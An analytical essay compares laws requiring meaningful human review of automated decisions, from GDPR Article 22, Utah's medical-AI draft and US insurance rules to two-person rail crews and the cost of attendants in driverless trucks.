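Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. An agency whose officials cannot change an automated result might therefore be breaking the law. An organisation can still make solely automated decisions like these if it needs them for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result.

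Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and twenty of the 41 policies in Green's survey have the same limit. If a human took part in the decision, Article 22 arguably does not apply. Suppose a lender turns down 100,000 applications a year. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 16,700 hours, or ten full-time employees, while spending five seconds on each would take about 139 hours, or one employee for a month. If any human participation is enough, the lender can avoid the rule with less than a hundredth of the staff time that a proper review would take.

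The applicants may then be worse off than if the lender had no reviewer, because they have lost the right to insist that a person look at their case, even though nobody has really done so.

European data protection authorities warned in their 2018 guidelines that a company cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement. The review must be more than a "token gesture", and the reviewer must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision.

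### When the score is the decision

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with another way around the rule in the SCHUFA case of December 2023. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave them a poor credit score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

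Otherwise the applicant could have received no explanation from anyone, since the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA said it had made no decision. Baum and Laux separate the legal meaning of "decision" from a person's causal role in the process, and the case shows why. The bank may well have needed an employee to issue any refusal, but that did not settle who or what had made the decision.

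Strong reliance on a score is hard to distinguish from justified agreement with it. An employee who follows the score in 98 percent of cases may not be reading the files, or may be reading them carefully and finding that the score is nearly always right. If applied mechanically, the test could flag a careful bank that uses an excellent score and miss a bank whose staff overrule a bad score at random.

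### Reviewers who had to be more than symbolic

Uber closed several drivers' accounts over suspected fraud and said that its staff had reviewed the cases. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it in April 2023 because Uber had not shown that the staff's role was much more than symbolic. In a related case, the appeal court ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to explain how it used automated earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores".

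The Uber ruling is probably most useful for leaving the burden of proof with the company. A driver cannot know how long an employee spent on the file, but the company can look up how long it was open, what else the employee consulted and how often flagged drivers kept their accounts. A lack of such records would weaken the company's case, though having them would not prove that the review was any good.

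Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the use of software to evaluate somebody's characteristics or behaviour. In earlier guidance on AI, the Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, said that reviewers must weigh up the software's recommendation, consider other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it.

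The Act also permits most solely automated decisions, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. An organisation that makes such a decision must tell the person affected and let them give their side, contest the result and get a human to intervene. A lender has less reason to use a token reviewer now that it can openly leave the decision to software. But it owes these safeguards only if no human was meaningfully involved, so it can still gain from exaggerating what its staff do.

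California's privacy agency completed its rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025, and businesses that use the technology for significant decisions must comply from January 2027. The rules cover software that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, hiring and healthcare. They do not apply if a person knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

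A reviewer who sees only the software's answer would fail this test, as would the motor-vehicle clerk who can't depart from what the computer allows. An earlier draft also covered software that substantially helped a person decide, but the agency dropped that part. A business whose reviewer passes the test therefore owes consumers no notice, opt-out or explanation under these rules, even if the reviewer always agrees with the software.

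### Oversight that could work

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and credit scoring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

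Baum and Laux note that Article 22 of the GDPR is widely read as requiring a person to approve each decision before it takes effect. They argue that Article 14 of the AI Act instead requires a person prepared to intervene in a process that would otherwise run without them. An organisation could therefore satisfy one law and break the other. A trained operator who watches a dashboard and can stop the system may meet Article 14, but the decisions may still be solely automated under Article 22. A clerk who approves each decision without reading it would not help the organisation comply with either law, at least if the courts follow the Amsterdam ruling.

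Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly concerns what overseers are able to do, and giving them a stop button doesn't ensure that they will use it. Awareness of automation bias doesn't seem to protect them much either, since doctors in Pakistan did worse with faulty advice even after 20 hours of training. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. In most such cases, two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it.

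Some systems also act too fast for anyone to intervene. Baum and Laux think people may have to oversee AI agents by setting limits before the agents run and revising those limits in light of what happens. Whether this would satisfy Article 14 will depend on how courts interpret "effectively".

The EU AI Act's duties on high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU's 2026 amendments postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety laws, such as lifts and toys.

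### Utah's draft

On 24 November 2026, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published a draft on AI in medicine that is much more specific about what a reviewer has to do. According to Nonalgorithmic, the office worked on the draft with state representative Dave Shallenberger for the 2027 legislative session, and calls it "not set in stone".

The draft sorts clinical AI into three classes. An assistive system may draft notes or suggest a diagnosis, but takes no clinical action until a licensed provider makes an "affirmative decision". A directive system acts before any provider sees its output, but must follow an approved protocol. An integrated autonomous system can diagnose patients, treat them or prescribe drugs "without meaningful review".

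Directive and autonomous systems could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state. Such an agreement subjects the company to regular audits but can give it time to fix a violation before any penalty. No agreement could waive liability for malpractice.

For a review to be meaningful, a licensed provider must have the power to alter or refuse the output, and must evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before the patient is affected by it. Five practices, which the draft names, do not count. The right-hand column gives the likely reason for excluding each:

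| Practice that does not count | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Checking a sample of the outputs | Errors affecting everybody outside the sample |
| Checking after the output has reached the patient | The chance to prevent the harm |
| Confirming only that the system ran or that a form is complete | Whether the output is right |
| Letting the output go ahead unless the clinician stops it | Errors that arrive while the clinician is busy or inattentive |
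| Review by a clinician with too many outputs, too little time or too little information | Errors that take a longer look or another document to find |

The exclusion of overloaded reviewers is the most unusual part, because it makes staffing a legal matter. Doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each case, as Cigna's reportedly did, would fail for lack of time even with full authority and excellent qualifications. The exclusion also seems to mean that the same software could be classified differently depending on the workload. A tool might be assistive in a hospital where each radiologist checks 40 of its reports a day, and autonomous in one where each checks 400. The second hospital would then be breaking the law unless it had an agreement. Somebody will have to decide how many outputs are too many. A hospital could start by timing a proper check.

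Utah's draft excludes approval by default, so a person who can stop a decision but does not have to approve it would not count as a reviewer. The operator with a dashboard might satisfy Article 14 in Europe but would not qualify in Utah. The draft allows some flexibility in timing. For instance, a clinician could review a day's outputs together in the evening if none of them reached a patient before then and the clinician considered each one. Baum and Laux also draw the line at whether a person can intervene before the decision takes effect, however long that takes.

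The exclusion of sampling is harder to defend on accuracy grounds. In the earlier example of selective review, a reviewer who saw every case nearly doubled the machine's errors, while one who saw only the tenth of cases the machine was least certain about reduced them. Utah's draft would classify the first arrangement as meaningful review and the second as autonomous AI. The state could still allow the second under an agreement, but a hospital that wanted to avoid the paperwork would have a reason to choose the first, which harms more patients.

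Utah also plans to use sampling to supervise its prescription-renewal pilot, after a doctor has checked the first 250 renewals in each group of drugs. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* puts the sample at about 10 percent.

The draft would also require hospitals to record in writing, for each AI tool, which version is running, which class it belongs to, which patients it is used on, who may act on its output, when a clinician must review or overrule it, who is told about failures, and who is legally responsible. Hospitals also could not make using a tool a condition of employment or payment. That should help reviewers who disagree with the software, although a hospital might still promote those who rarely disagree.

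### Who would pay under Utah's rules

The office says on its page *Policy Work* that it wants the people who really made a decision to answer for it, not just "whoever is easiest to name". Elish calls this problem of misplaced blame the moral crumple zone, and the draft makes a serious attempt to solve it.

Under the draft, neither using AI nor declining to use it would by itself be negligent. If a clinician acted on an incorrect output, a court would presume that the clinician had met the standard of care, unless the system had shown something that could reasonably have revealed the error. A patient could overturn the presumption by showing that a reasonable provider would have caught the error. The hospital and the developer would get no such protection, including for how they chose, configured or monitored the system.

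If a system acts before a clinician reviews its output, patients could sue whoever controls the system as they would a healthcare provider. That includes the developer and anyone else who can in practice configure, constrain or switch off the system, and a patient could recover full damages from any one of them. Nonalgorithmic points out that a hospital might qualify.

This follows control fairly closely, but it may also encourage clinicians to agree with the machine. As Nonalgorithmic describes the draft, a clinician who follows a wrong output has a presumption in their favor, while one who wrongly rejects a correct output has only the assurance that not using AI is not in itself a breach. In the earlier formula, the draft lowers F, the blame for following a false flag, and leaves M, the blame for dismissing a correct one, roughly unchanged. A clinician who mainly wants to avoid blame would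 then follow flags that are even less likely to be right.

The presumption also depends on what the clinician could see. A screen that shows only a conclusion makes errors harder to detect, so a clinician who used one would be better protected than one who had the patient's full records and missed a clue. This is fair to the clinician, but it is good for patients only if the hospital, which has no such protection, responds by buying a better screen.

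### Insurance denials

The most common American rules on human review of medical AI apply to insurers. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) describes a survey in which 84 percent of 93 insurance companies in 16 states used AI or machine learning for some purpose. Several states now let only a licensed clinician deny a claim on medical grounds. Illinois, for example, requires a "clinical peer" to make the decision and bars insurers from relying solely on an automated process.

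*States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) lists human oversight of denials among the main themes of this year's legislation. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that 22 states had enacted 33 laws on AI in healthcare by the end of July. *AI health insurance laws* (RISE Health, 2026) counts seven states with new rules on coverage decisions this year, and most of those rules take effect in January 2027.

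These laws require human review of denials but usually not of approvals. When a reviewer can only confirm or overturn a denial, the review can only help the patient, and the insurer pays for any treatment approved by mistake. Lawmakers deliberately gave more weight to preventing wrong denials, which is reasonable when a wrong denial may leave someone without treatment.

The requirement also makes denying a claim more expensive, but the insurer controls by how much, because it decides how long the review takes. Suppose a doctor costs $180 an hour. A ten-minute review costs $30, so the insurer saves nothing by denying a $25 claim. A 1.2-second review costs six cents, so almost any denial saves the insurer money.

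In KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance*, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz says most of the state legislation he has seen requires a human to sign off on the AI's decision without specifying what that means or how much review is enough. He expects people to get a little lazy over time and approve whatever the computer suggests. If he is right, these laws have the same weakness as the word "solely" in European law, except that no appeal court has yet clarified what review they require.

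Some laws instead require the software to take the individual's circumstances into account. Alabama, for instance, requires insurers that use AI for prior authorisation (approval before treatment) to base decisions on the patient's clinical history and circumstances. This may help patients more than review by a hurried doctor. A program that ignores half of each patient's records will repeat the same mistake in thousands of cases, and the insurer can stop it with one change to the program.

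Many patients get no protection from these laws. Most Americans with insurance through work are in plans their employers fund directly, and KFF explains that federal law generally exempts those plans from state insurance rules. Nearly all the state laws also concern decisions about whether a treatment is medically necessary. Insurers may therefore still be free to let software reject a claim because the plan excludes the treatment, even if the software has misread the plan. The Trump administration wants Congress to override many state AI laws, which could remove some of these protections.

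Older federal rules may cover part of what is missing. Employers' plans must give every claim a "full and fair" review, though regulators have not said what that means when AI is involved. The US Department of Labor sued one large claims administrator for automatically denying claims in bulk without assessing each one, and the settlement compensated patients. The department did not have to prove that the company had used AI, which helps because insurers and their critics disagree about what counts as AI. Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run for older and disabled Americans, may not determine medical necessity with software that ignores individual circumstances, and a health professional must review any denial based on medical necessity.

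### Medicare's trial

The US government is testing a rule of this kind in its own Medicare programme, through a trial called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model. In January 2026 traditional Medicare, which had mostly paid for treatment without prior approval, began requiring it for 13 services in six states. Private companies use AI to help assess the requests.

Hanson (2026) explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that a human clinician must review every denial. But the companies' pay depends on requests that do not lead to a paid claim, so they earn more when the reviewers they employ deny a request. A company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal.

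That penalty is weaker than it sounds because, as DLA Piper (2026) points out, an appeal is possible only after the provider has performed the service and submitted a claim. A patient who can't risk the bill may go without the service, leaving nothing to appeal. If, hypothetically, one wrong denial in twenty led to a successful appeal, the company would still be paid for the other nineteen unless Medicare found them some other way. Medicare has said it will penalise inappropriate denials.

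The only reported figures on what the reviewers do come from Texas. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) reports that about 62 percent of requests there were approved at first, rising to 84 percent after physicians reviewed the rest. The physicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests they reviewed, or 58 percent, so they were not approving the computer's answers in bulk.

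It is less clear what they were correcting. Some requests may have failed at first because a document was missing, and succeeded when the doctor's office sent it. In that case, a better form might have helped as much as the physician's review. The figures also don't show how many of the 16 final refusals were wrong. Approval rates in Medicare Advantage often exceed 90 percent, but those rates are for different services. Medicare chose these 13 services because it thought they were prone to fraud or misuse. The Texas figures also cover only a short period.

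Between January and March, Medicare wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials that it questioned. The letters became public through a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. EFF's *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes about 1,000 pages of earlier records as showing widespread delays and denials, along with reports of harm to patients. EFF opposes the programme as it stands, so its summary is not neutral, but Medicare raised similar concerns in its letters. EFF also warns that AI recommendations often influence the clinicians who are meant to check them.

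Even a review that reaches the right answer can delay a patient's treatment and require extra travel. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old Oklahoma cattle farmer who gets regular injections for back pain. Curry made a long trip in February, learned on arrival that he now needed approval, and had to come back a month or so later, spending ten hours on the road in all. His clinic then wanted him to make another trip to fill in a form. The approval requirement caused this delay and would have done so with or without AI.

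In July the Senate voted along party lines against ending the trial (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*).

### The rules side by side

The table compares what each set of rules requires of the person. The entries for Europe and Britain include official guidance as well as the law.

| Rule | When the person must act | Attention to the individual case | Authority to change the result | Competence | Limit on workload |
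|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Before the decision, or on request after some automated ones | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| UK Act of 2025 | While the decision is made, or on request afterwards | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| California's 2025 rules | Before the decision | Yes, including other relevant information | Yes | Must be able to interpret the output | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | While the system is in use | Not for every case | Yes, and to stop the system | Yes, with training | No |
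| Utah's draft | Before the output reaches the patient | Yes | Yes | Licensed provider | Yes, but no number |
| State laws on insurance denials | Before a denial | Varies | Yes | Licensed clinician, sometimes a peer | Rarely defined |
| Medicare's trial | Before a denial | Every denial | Yes, presumably | Clinician | None reported |

The rules also serve different roles. Article 22 and its British replacement partly serve the dignitary role because they give people a chance to be heard, and courts have also used them to make companies give explanations. Article 14 is meant to correct errors and, through the power to stop the system, to provide resilience. Utah's draft combines correction with accountability. The insurance laws try to correct only wrongful denials, and make denials slower and more expensive. California's test describes a reviewer who corrects errors, but a business may employ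 one mainly to stay outside the rules, which makes the reviewer close to a stand-in.

A reviewer could meet every condition in the table and still make decisions worse. None of these rules requires anyone to measure how many of the machine's errors reviewers catch, or how many correct outputs they replace with wrong ones. Some do require checks on the machine. A separate California law, for example, requires insurers to periodically assess their AI tools for accuracy, but the doctor who signs the denials faces no similar test.

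A high rate of agreement between an AI tool and its reviewers does not show that the reviewers read its work. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that an AI tool in one of its medical pilots usually has to reach a set rate of agreement with the clinicians checking its work before the state relaxes supervision. If a clinician approved everything unread, the rate would be 100 percent and the tool would pass. The rate would be much more informative if the clinicians decided some cases before seeing the tool's answer.

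A law could require organisations to test their reviewers with seeded errors and with outputs known to be correct. Lawmakers would then have to choose a pass mark, which they have not yet done even for machines. Tanner reports that Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, asked whether 95 percent accuracy would be good enough for software that detects sepsis, or 80 percent, or 70, and said, "We don't know the answer to these questions." But a regulator could make organisations publish their reviewers' catch rates and false override rates without setting a pass mark.

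## Drivers and train crews: safety and the protection of jobs

Publishing the share of errors that reviewers catch would help a regulator who wants fewer errors, but it would not interest a legislator who mainly wants to keep people in work. A job-protection rule sets how many people must be present but not what they must achieve. If a state requires a driver in every self-driving truck, the job exists whether or not the driver prevents crashes.

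The legal scholar Frank Pasquale, whose work Crootof and colleagues discuss, thinks robots should complement professionals rather than replace them. He argues that meaningful work supports people's self-worth and helps communities govern themselves. Workers are expensive, but they spend their wages, and businesses would have trouble finding customers if they automated every job.

These arguments do not all support the same policy. The argument about spending supports giving people money, which a government can do without keeping them in trucking jobs. The argument about meaningful work is stronger for drivers than for attendants who monitor self-driving trucks. Community control may be the hardest to replace, since people who do a job usually keep some say in how it is done, which payments would not give them.

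Crootof and colleagues object that protecting jobs this way may harm other people. Keeping truckers at the wheel would save their jobs but could cause more accidents and make shipping more expensive. Job protection also tends to favour people who already have the jobs over everyone else. Few people like to argue for a rule on those grounds, so its supporters often talk about safety instead.

The test suggested earlier was to ask supporters whether they would drop the rule if the machine did better alone. It works only if they say in advance what safety standard the machine must meet, what evidence would show that it has, and who would judge that evidence. Otherwise they can always ask for more miles of testing. It also helps to ask whether they would drop the rule if every displaced worker were fully compensated. Someone who cares about both safety and jobs can honestly refuse to drop it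 until both conditions are met.

Companies deserve a similar question. If trucks turned out to crash less with a person in the cab, would the companies pay for one?

### From firemen to two-person crews

Railroads and unions have argued for most of a century about whether trains need a second crew member for safety. On steam locomotives, firemen shovelled coal and kept up the boiler pressure. Diesel locomotives had no fire to tend, but in 1937 American unions won an agreement that kept firemen on most of them, partly on the grounds that a second person could watch the track. The railroads called this featherbedding. In 1963 Congress sent the dispute to compulsory arbitration, and the arbitrators let the railroads phase out about 90 percent of firemen's jobs on freight trains and in yards, though most long-serving firemen could stay until they retired or left.

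Crews kept shrinking, from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to the Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). The two are an engineer, who drives the train, and a conductor, who is in charge of the crew, talks to dispatchers and deals with mechanical problems.

In 2013 a crude oil train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and the explosions and fires killed 47 people. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety in the United States, proposed a minimum crew of two in 2016 but withdrew the proposal in 2019 for lack of evidence. A court threw out the withdrawal, and the FRA adopted a new version of the rule in 2024.

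The 2024 rule requires two people on most trains but allows exceptions. Smaller railroads can keep a one-person operation that was at least two years old when the rule took effect, or start a new one if it carries no hazardous materials. They must notify the FRA and adopt certain safety measures. The largest railroads need the FRA's permission, and to get it they must submit a detailed risk assessment and satisfy the agency that one person would be "as safe or safer than" two. If the FRA agrees, they must report safety data every year.

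The rule therefore includes a version of the test, since the requirement no longer applies once a railroad meets the standard. The railroads told the court that the standard was "virtually impossible to satisfy in practice". The court found no support for this, but the rule was new, and the FRA's handling of the first serious applications will be better evidence than the rule's wording of whether railroads can meet the standard. The FRA could make the test more convincing by publishing in advance what trial results would be good enough.

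### Whether the second person makes trains safer

The FRA pointed out that some freight trains had grown to nearly three miles long, and that the rate of accidents caused by human factors had risen by more than 40 percent between 2013 and 2022. Neither fact is much evidence about crew size. Judge Elizabeth Branch, who dissented, noted that the FRA had not connected the accidents to the number of people on board. The large railroads all had at least two people on their main-line trains, so much of the increase presumably happened on trains that already complied.

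Reuters reports that the rule followed a union campaign to maintain crew levels, amid scrutiny of rail safety after the 2023 derailment in East Palestine, Ohio. That train had three people on board when an overheated wheel bearing derailed it. Better detectors beside the track would probably have done more to prevent the accident than a fourth person.

The case for a conductor is stronger when it rests on particular tasks. Automatic train control can prevent some collisions and stop a train from speeding, but the FRA identified eight safety functions that a conductor performs and the system does not. A conductor can set hand brakes, separate cars to open a blocked crossing, or tell firefighters what a burning train is carrying. One former engineer said that when a small child on the track did not respond to the horn and bell, the conductor ran out onto the nose of the locomotive to warn the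 child. The engineer credited this with saving the child's life.

Stories like this show that a second person can help, but not how often. People are also more likely to write to a regulator about a rescue than about a year in which nothing happened or a moment when a colleague distracted them. More than 98.5 percent of the roughly 13,500 comments supported the rule, which is good evidence that it was popular.

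In 2019 the FRA attributed the accident in Quebec to a crew member's failure to follow the rules rather than to the lack of a colleague, though a colleague might have noticed the failure. After another oil-train accident, in North Dakota, a larger crew helped to contain the fire, but the FRA concluded, also in 2019, that one person with a good emergency plan could have done the same. The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* argues that one-person crews have operated safely. But none of the largest railroads uses them on its main lines, so that record comes from smaller operations and may not apply to a three-mile train.

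In August 2026 the court upheld the rule by two votes to one, and it remains in effect. The judges were deciding whether the FRA had acted reasonably, not whether two-person crews are safer than one-person crews. They accepted that a regulator may act before it has conclusive data, quoting an earlier ruling that an agency "need not suffer the flood before building the levee". Acting early is sensible when accidents are rare and terrible, but the same reasoning could justify requiring a third crew member.

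The two sides also disagreed about cost. The FRA estimated $6.6 million over ten years, mostly for applying for and keeping exceptions. It counted no wages, because the large railroads already employed two people per train. The railroads said the savings they would have to give up were the largest cost. If the rule kept even 1,000 conductors in jobs that the railroads would otherwise have cut, at $120,000 a year each, it would cost $1.2 billion over a decade. The FRA's low estimate is right only if the railroads would have kept the conductors anyway or can easily get permission to do without them, and in either case the rule protects few jobs.

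The Trump administration defended the rule, which it had inherited from the Biden administration. The engineers' union, BLET, called the ruling a victory for safety and praised the administration's "commitment to two-person crews", which is a slightly different goal from safety.

### California's three bills

The arguments about trucks are similar, except that the rules determine whether anyone is on board at all. In 2023 California's legislature passed a bill, AB 316, that would have required a human safety operator in self-driving vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it as unnecessary. Fortune (2023) reports that Lorena Gonzalez Fletcher, who headed the California Labor Federation, said driverless trucks were dangerous and that removing drivers would eliminate a quarter of a million jobs in the state. She also promised to fight "to make sure that robots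 do not replace human drivers", a demand that making the trucks safer would not satisfy.

The legislature passed a nearly identical bill, AB 2286, the next year. The Teamsters (2024) said it would "protect union trucking jobs and keep streets safe". Newsom vetoed this one too. In *AB 2286 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) noted that California was the only state actively prohibiting heavy self-driving vehicles. He also rejected the idea that the state had to choose between innovation and worker protection, but that statement did not explain what would happen to the drivers.

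The third bill, AB 33, would have required a human operator in any self-driving vehicle delivering commercial goods to a home, or to a business for its own use or retail sale. LegiScan's *CA AB33* records that the bill passed the Assembly by 57 votes to 7 in May 2025 but stalled in the Senate that September. It was still on the inactive list in July 2026.

There was a reasonable safety argument for AB 33. Local streets have more unpredictable traffic than freeways, and the operator would have been trained to drive the vehicle and shut it off. The operator would therefore have had a real function, though taking over at short notice would still have been difficult. But the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 33 (Aguiar-Curry)* (2025) observed that the state would be banning driverless deliveries of goods while allowing driverless cars to carry "far more precious cargo, a human". The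 bill would also have banned a small delivery vehicle made by the robotics company Nuro, which was limited to 25 miles an hour and had no provision for a human operator. It is hard to justify on safety grounds requiring an operator in a slow vehicle carrying groceries but not in a taxi.

The labour federation, one of the bill's sponsors, said the aim was "to ensure job protection and consumer safety". The bill's author also complained that companies had offered no clear plan for moving delivery workers into other jobs.

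AB 33 would have made the state report by 2031, or five years after testing began, on whether to keep, change or drop the requirement. This is close to asking supporters what would end the rule, but the report had to cover employment as well as safety, and the bill set no standard for either. Officials could have found that the vehicles were safer without operators and still recommended keeping them. Requiring separate conclusions on safety and jobs would have made it harder to use one concern to disguise the other.

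The companies' arguments deserve the same suspicion, partly because the companies stand to save drivers' pay and tend to mention this less when they talk to legislators about safety. They stressed that more than 40,000 people died on American roads in 2023 and that software does not drink, text or fall asleep. Companies often add that human error causes 94 percent of collisions. But the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimated that self-driving vehicles would avoid only about a third of the crashes that human error causes, unless their designers put safety ahead of speed and convenience.

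In April 2026 California lifted its ban on heavy self-driving vehicles. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must test for 500,000 miles with a safety driver and then another 500,000 without one before it can apply to operate commercially. It must also submit a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle and its operation are safe. The California Teamsters are challenging these rules in court.

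### What the crash records can show

Half a million miles of testing is not enough to compare crash rates. The Assembly committee cites American figures for 2013 of about 77 injuries and one death per 100 million miles driven. At those rates, 500,000 miles would produce about 0.4 injuries. If injuries occurred independently, a truck as safe as the average vehicle would complete the test without injuring anybody about 68 percent of the time. A truck twice as dangerous would do so about 46 percent of the time. The test can reveal that a truck is very dangerous, but the state will have to rely mainly on the safety case to distinguish good trucks from mediocre ones.

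Death rates take far longer to compare. A fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its rate was no higher than one death per 100 million miles. In 2025 the companies' trade association reported a combined 70 million autonomous miles for its members.

Injuries are common enough that driverless cars, at least, can already be compared with human drivers. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compared its first 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. It found 85 percent fewer crashes involving serious injuries. Waymo did the analysis itself, but the difference is large enough to make a general claim that driverless cars are dangerous hard to defend.

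Waymo's taxi record is much weaker evidence about the safety of driverless trucks. A loaded truck takes longer to stop than a car and does more damage in a crash. Waymo's taxis drove mostly on city streets, whereas California's 2024 draft rules would have kept heavy trucks to roads with speed limits of 50 miles an hour or more. One company's results are also weak evidence about another company's software. The taxi record shows that removing the driver doesn't necessarily make a vehicle dangerous, which is a reason to test driverless trucks but not to approve them without testing.

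Crash records also leave out some problems. In 2023, San Francisco officials complained about driverless cars that stopped in traffic, sometimes for hours. A car that blocks a fire engine without hitting anything may never appear in crash records.

### A person in the vehicle or on a screen

A stalled car can get help from somebody who is not in it. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) analyses a California bill that distinguishes several such jobs. An attendant, which the bill does not require, is included here for comparison:

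| Person | What they can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Attendant in the vehicle | Help at once, including with passengers or cargo | One is needed for every vehicle |
| Remote assistant | Advise the software, give it a new goal or tell it to stop safely | Cannot steer or brake, and needs a connection |
| Remote driver | Steer and brake from elsewhere | Needs a fast, reliable connection and time to understand the scene |
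| Local incident technician | Move the vehicle and talk to emergency crews | Has to get there |

Remote assistants are cheap because few vehicles need help at any one time. Suppose 300 cars each need three minutes of help every ten hours. That adds up to about 90 minutes of help per hour, so two assistants could just about handle the average load, and ten would rarely keep a car waiting. But if a power cut or a software fault stopped all 300 cars at once, ten assistants would need an hour and a half to deal with them. Attendants in the cars could all start immediately, so their advantage is greatest in failures that affect a whole fleet, provided that a person in the car can do something about them.

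Senator Dave Cortese, who wrote SB 1246, said that remote operators could be responsible for dozens of vehicles at a time. *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from his office, describes a driverless car that got stranded near a grass fire in August 2025. A highway patrol officer took about 30 minutes to get in and move it. The version of the bill that the committee examined in July 2026 would require companies to employ enough remote staff to answer every call immediately and to send technicians when needed. The legislature later passed the bill and sent it to the governor.

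The July version also included a small job-protection rule, which required the technicians to work for the manufacturer or for a contractor with at least 50 technicians. The committee called this "seemingly arbitrary, at least as it relates to public safety", since a small towing firm nearby might arrive sooner. It added that the condition could encourage employment. One could ask supporters whether they would let a smaller firm do the work if it had the same response time and training.

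Some proposals would require a person even in automated vehicles that carry passengers. A California bill of 2019, SB 336, would have required an operator on every fully automated transit vehicle until 2025, but it died in committee. In 2025 Boston's city council considered requiring a person in self-driving cars, including robotaxis. The expiry date in SB 336 would have ended the requirement without another vote, but it would have done so whether or not the vehicles were ready. An expiry date therefore works better alongside a safety standard than in place of one.

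### What an attendant costs

The American Transportation Research Institute, a trucking research group, put drivers' wages and benefits at about $1 per mile in 2024, out of a total operating cost of about $2.26. At that rate, drivers for 1,000 trucks that each cover 100,000 miles a year cost about $100 million annually. An attendant might earn less than a driver, but probably not much less if the law requires the same licence.

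American transport officials have recently valued preventing one death at between $13 million and $14 million in assessing safety measures. To justify $100 million, the attendants would have to prevent about seven deaths in 100 million miles. Ordinary traffic causes about one death over that distance. The attendants would need to prevent fewer deaths if the calculation included injuries, damaged freight and blocked roads, but a truck that needed an attendant to prevent seven deaths over that distance should not be on the road.

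A permanent attendant in a well-tested truck is hard to justify by safety alone. A safety driver is easier to justify in a fleet's first months, because nobody yet knows how dangerous the fleet is and the driver also helps the engineers find faults.

Most of the $100 million, though, goes to 1,000 people and their families, which is what supporters of job protection want. The fair comparison is with other ways of helping the same people.

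### Paying drivers instead of keeping them in the cab

Wage insurance pays displaced workers some or all of the difference when their next job pays less. Suppose that the 1,000 drivers earned $80,000 each, apart from benefits. In the first year, 800 of them find jobs at $55,000 and 200 find nothing. These figures are invented, and the replacement payments are more generous than most real programmes:

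| Policy | Cost in the first year | Cost per driverless mile |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all 1,000 in the trucks | $100 million | $1.00 |
| Make up the lost pay of the 800 | $20 million | $0.20 |
| Replace the full pay of the 200 | $16 million | $0.16 |
| Retrain all 1,000 at $15,000 each | $15 million | $0.15 |

Together, the last three policies cost $51 million, about half as much as keeping the drivers where they are. A levy of 51 cents on each driverless mile would pay for them and leave the companies with 49 cents of the saving, from which they would still have to pay for sensors and remote staff. A levy that took the whole saving would work much like a ban, because companies would have no reason to automate.

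The comparison depends on how drivers fare afterwards. If only 300 of them found new jobs in the first year, topping up their pay and replacing the pay of the other 700 would cost $63.5 million, not counting retraining. An older driver in a small town may never find another job that pays $55,000, and retraining helps only if employers nearby are hiring for the new skill. Wage insurance does little for people who remain out of work, so they need other support.

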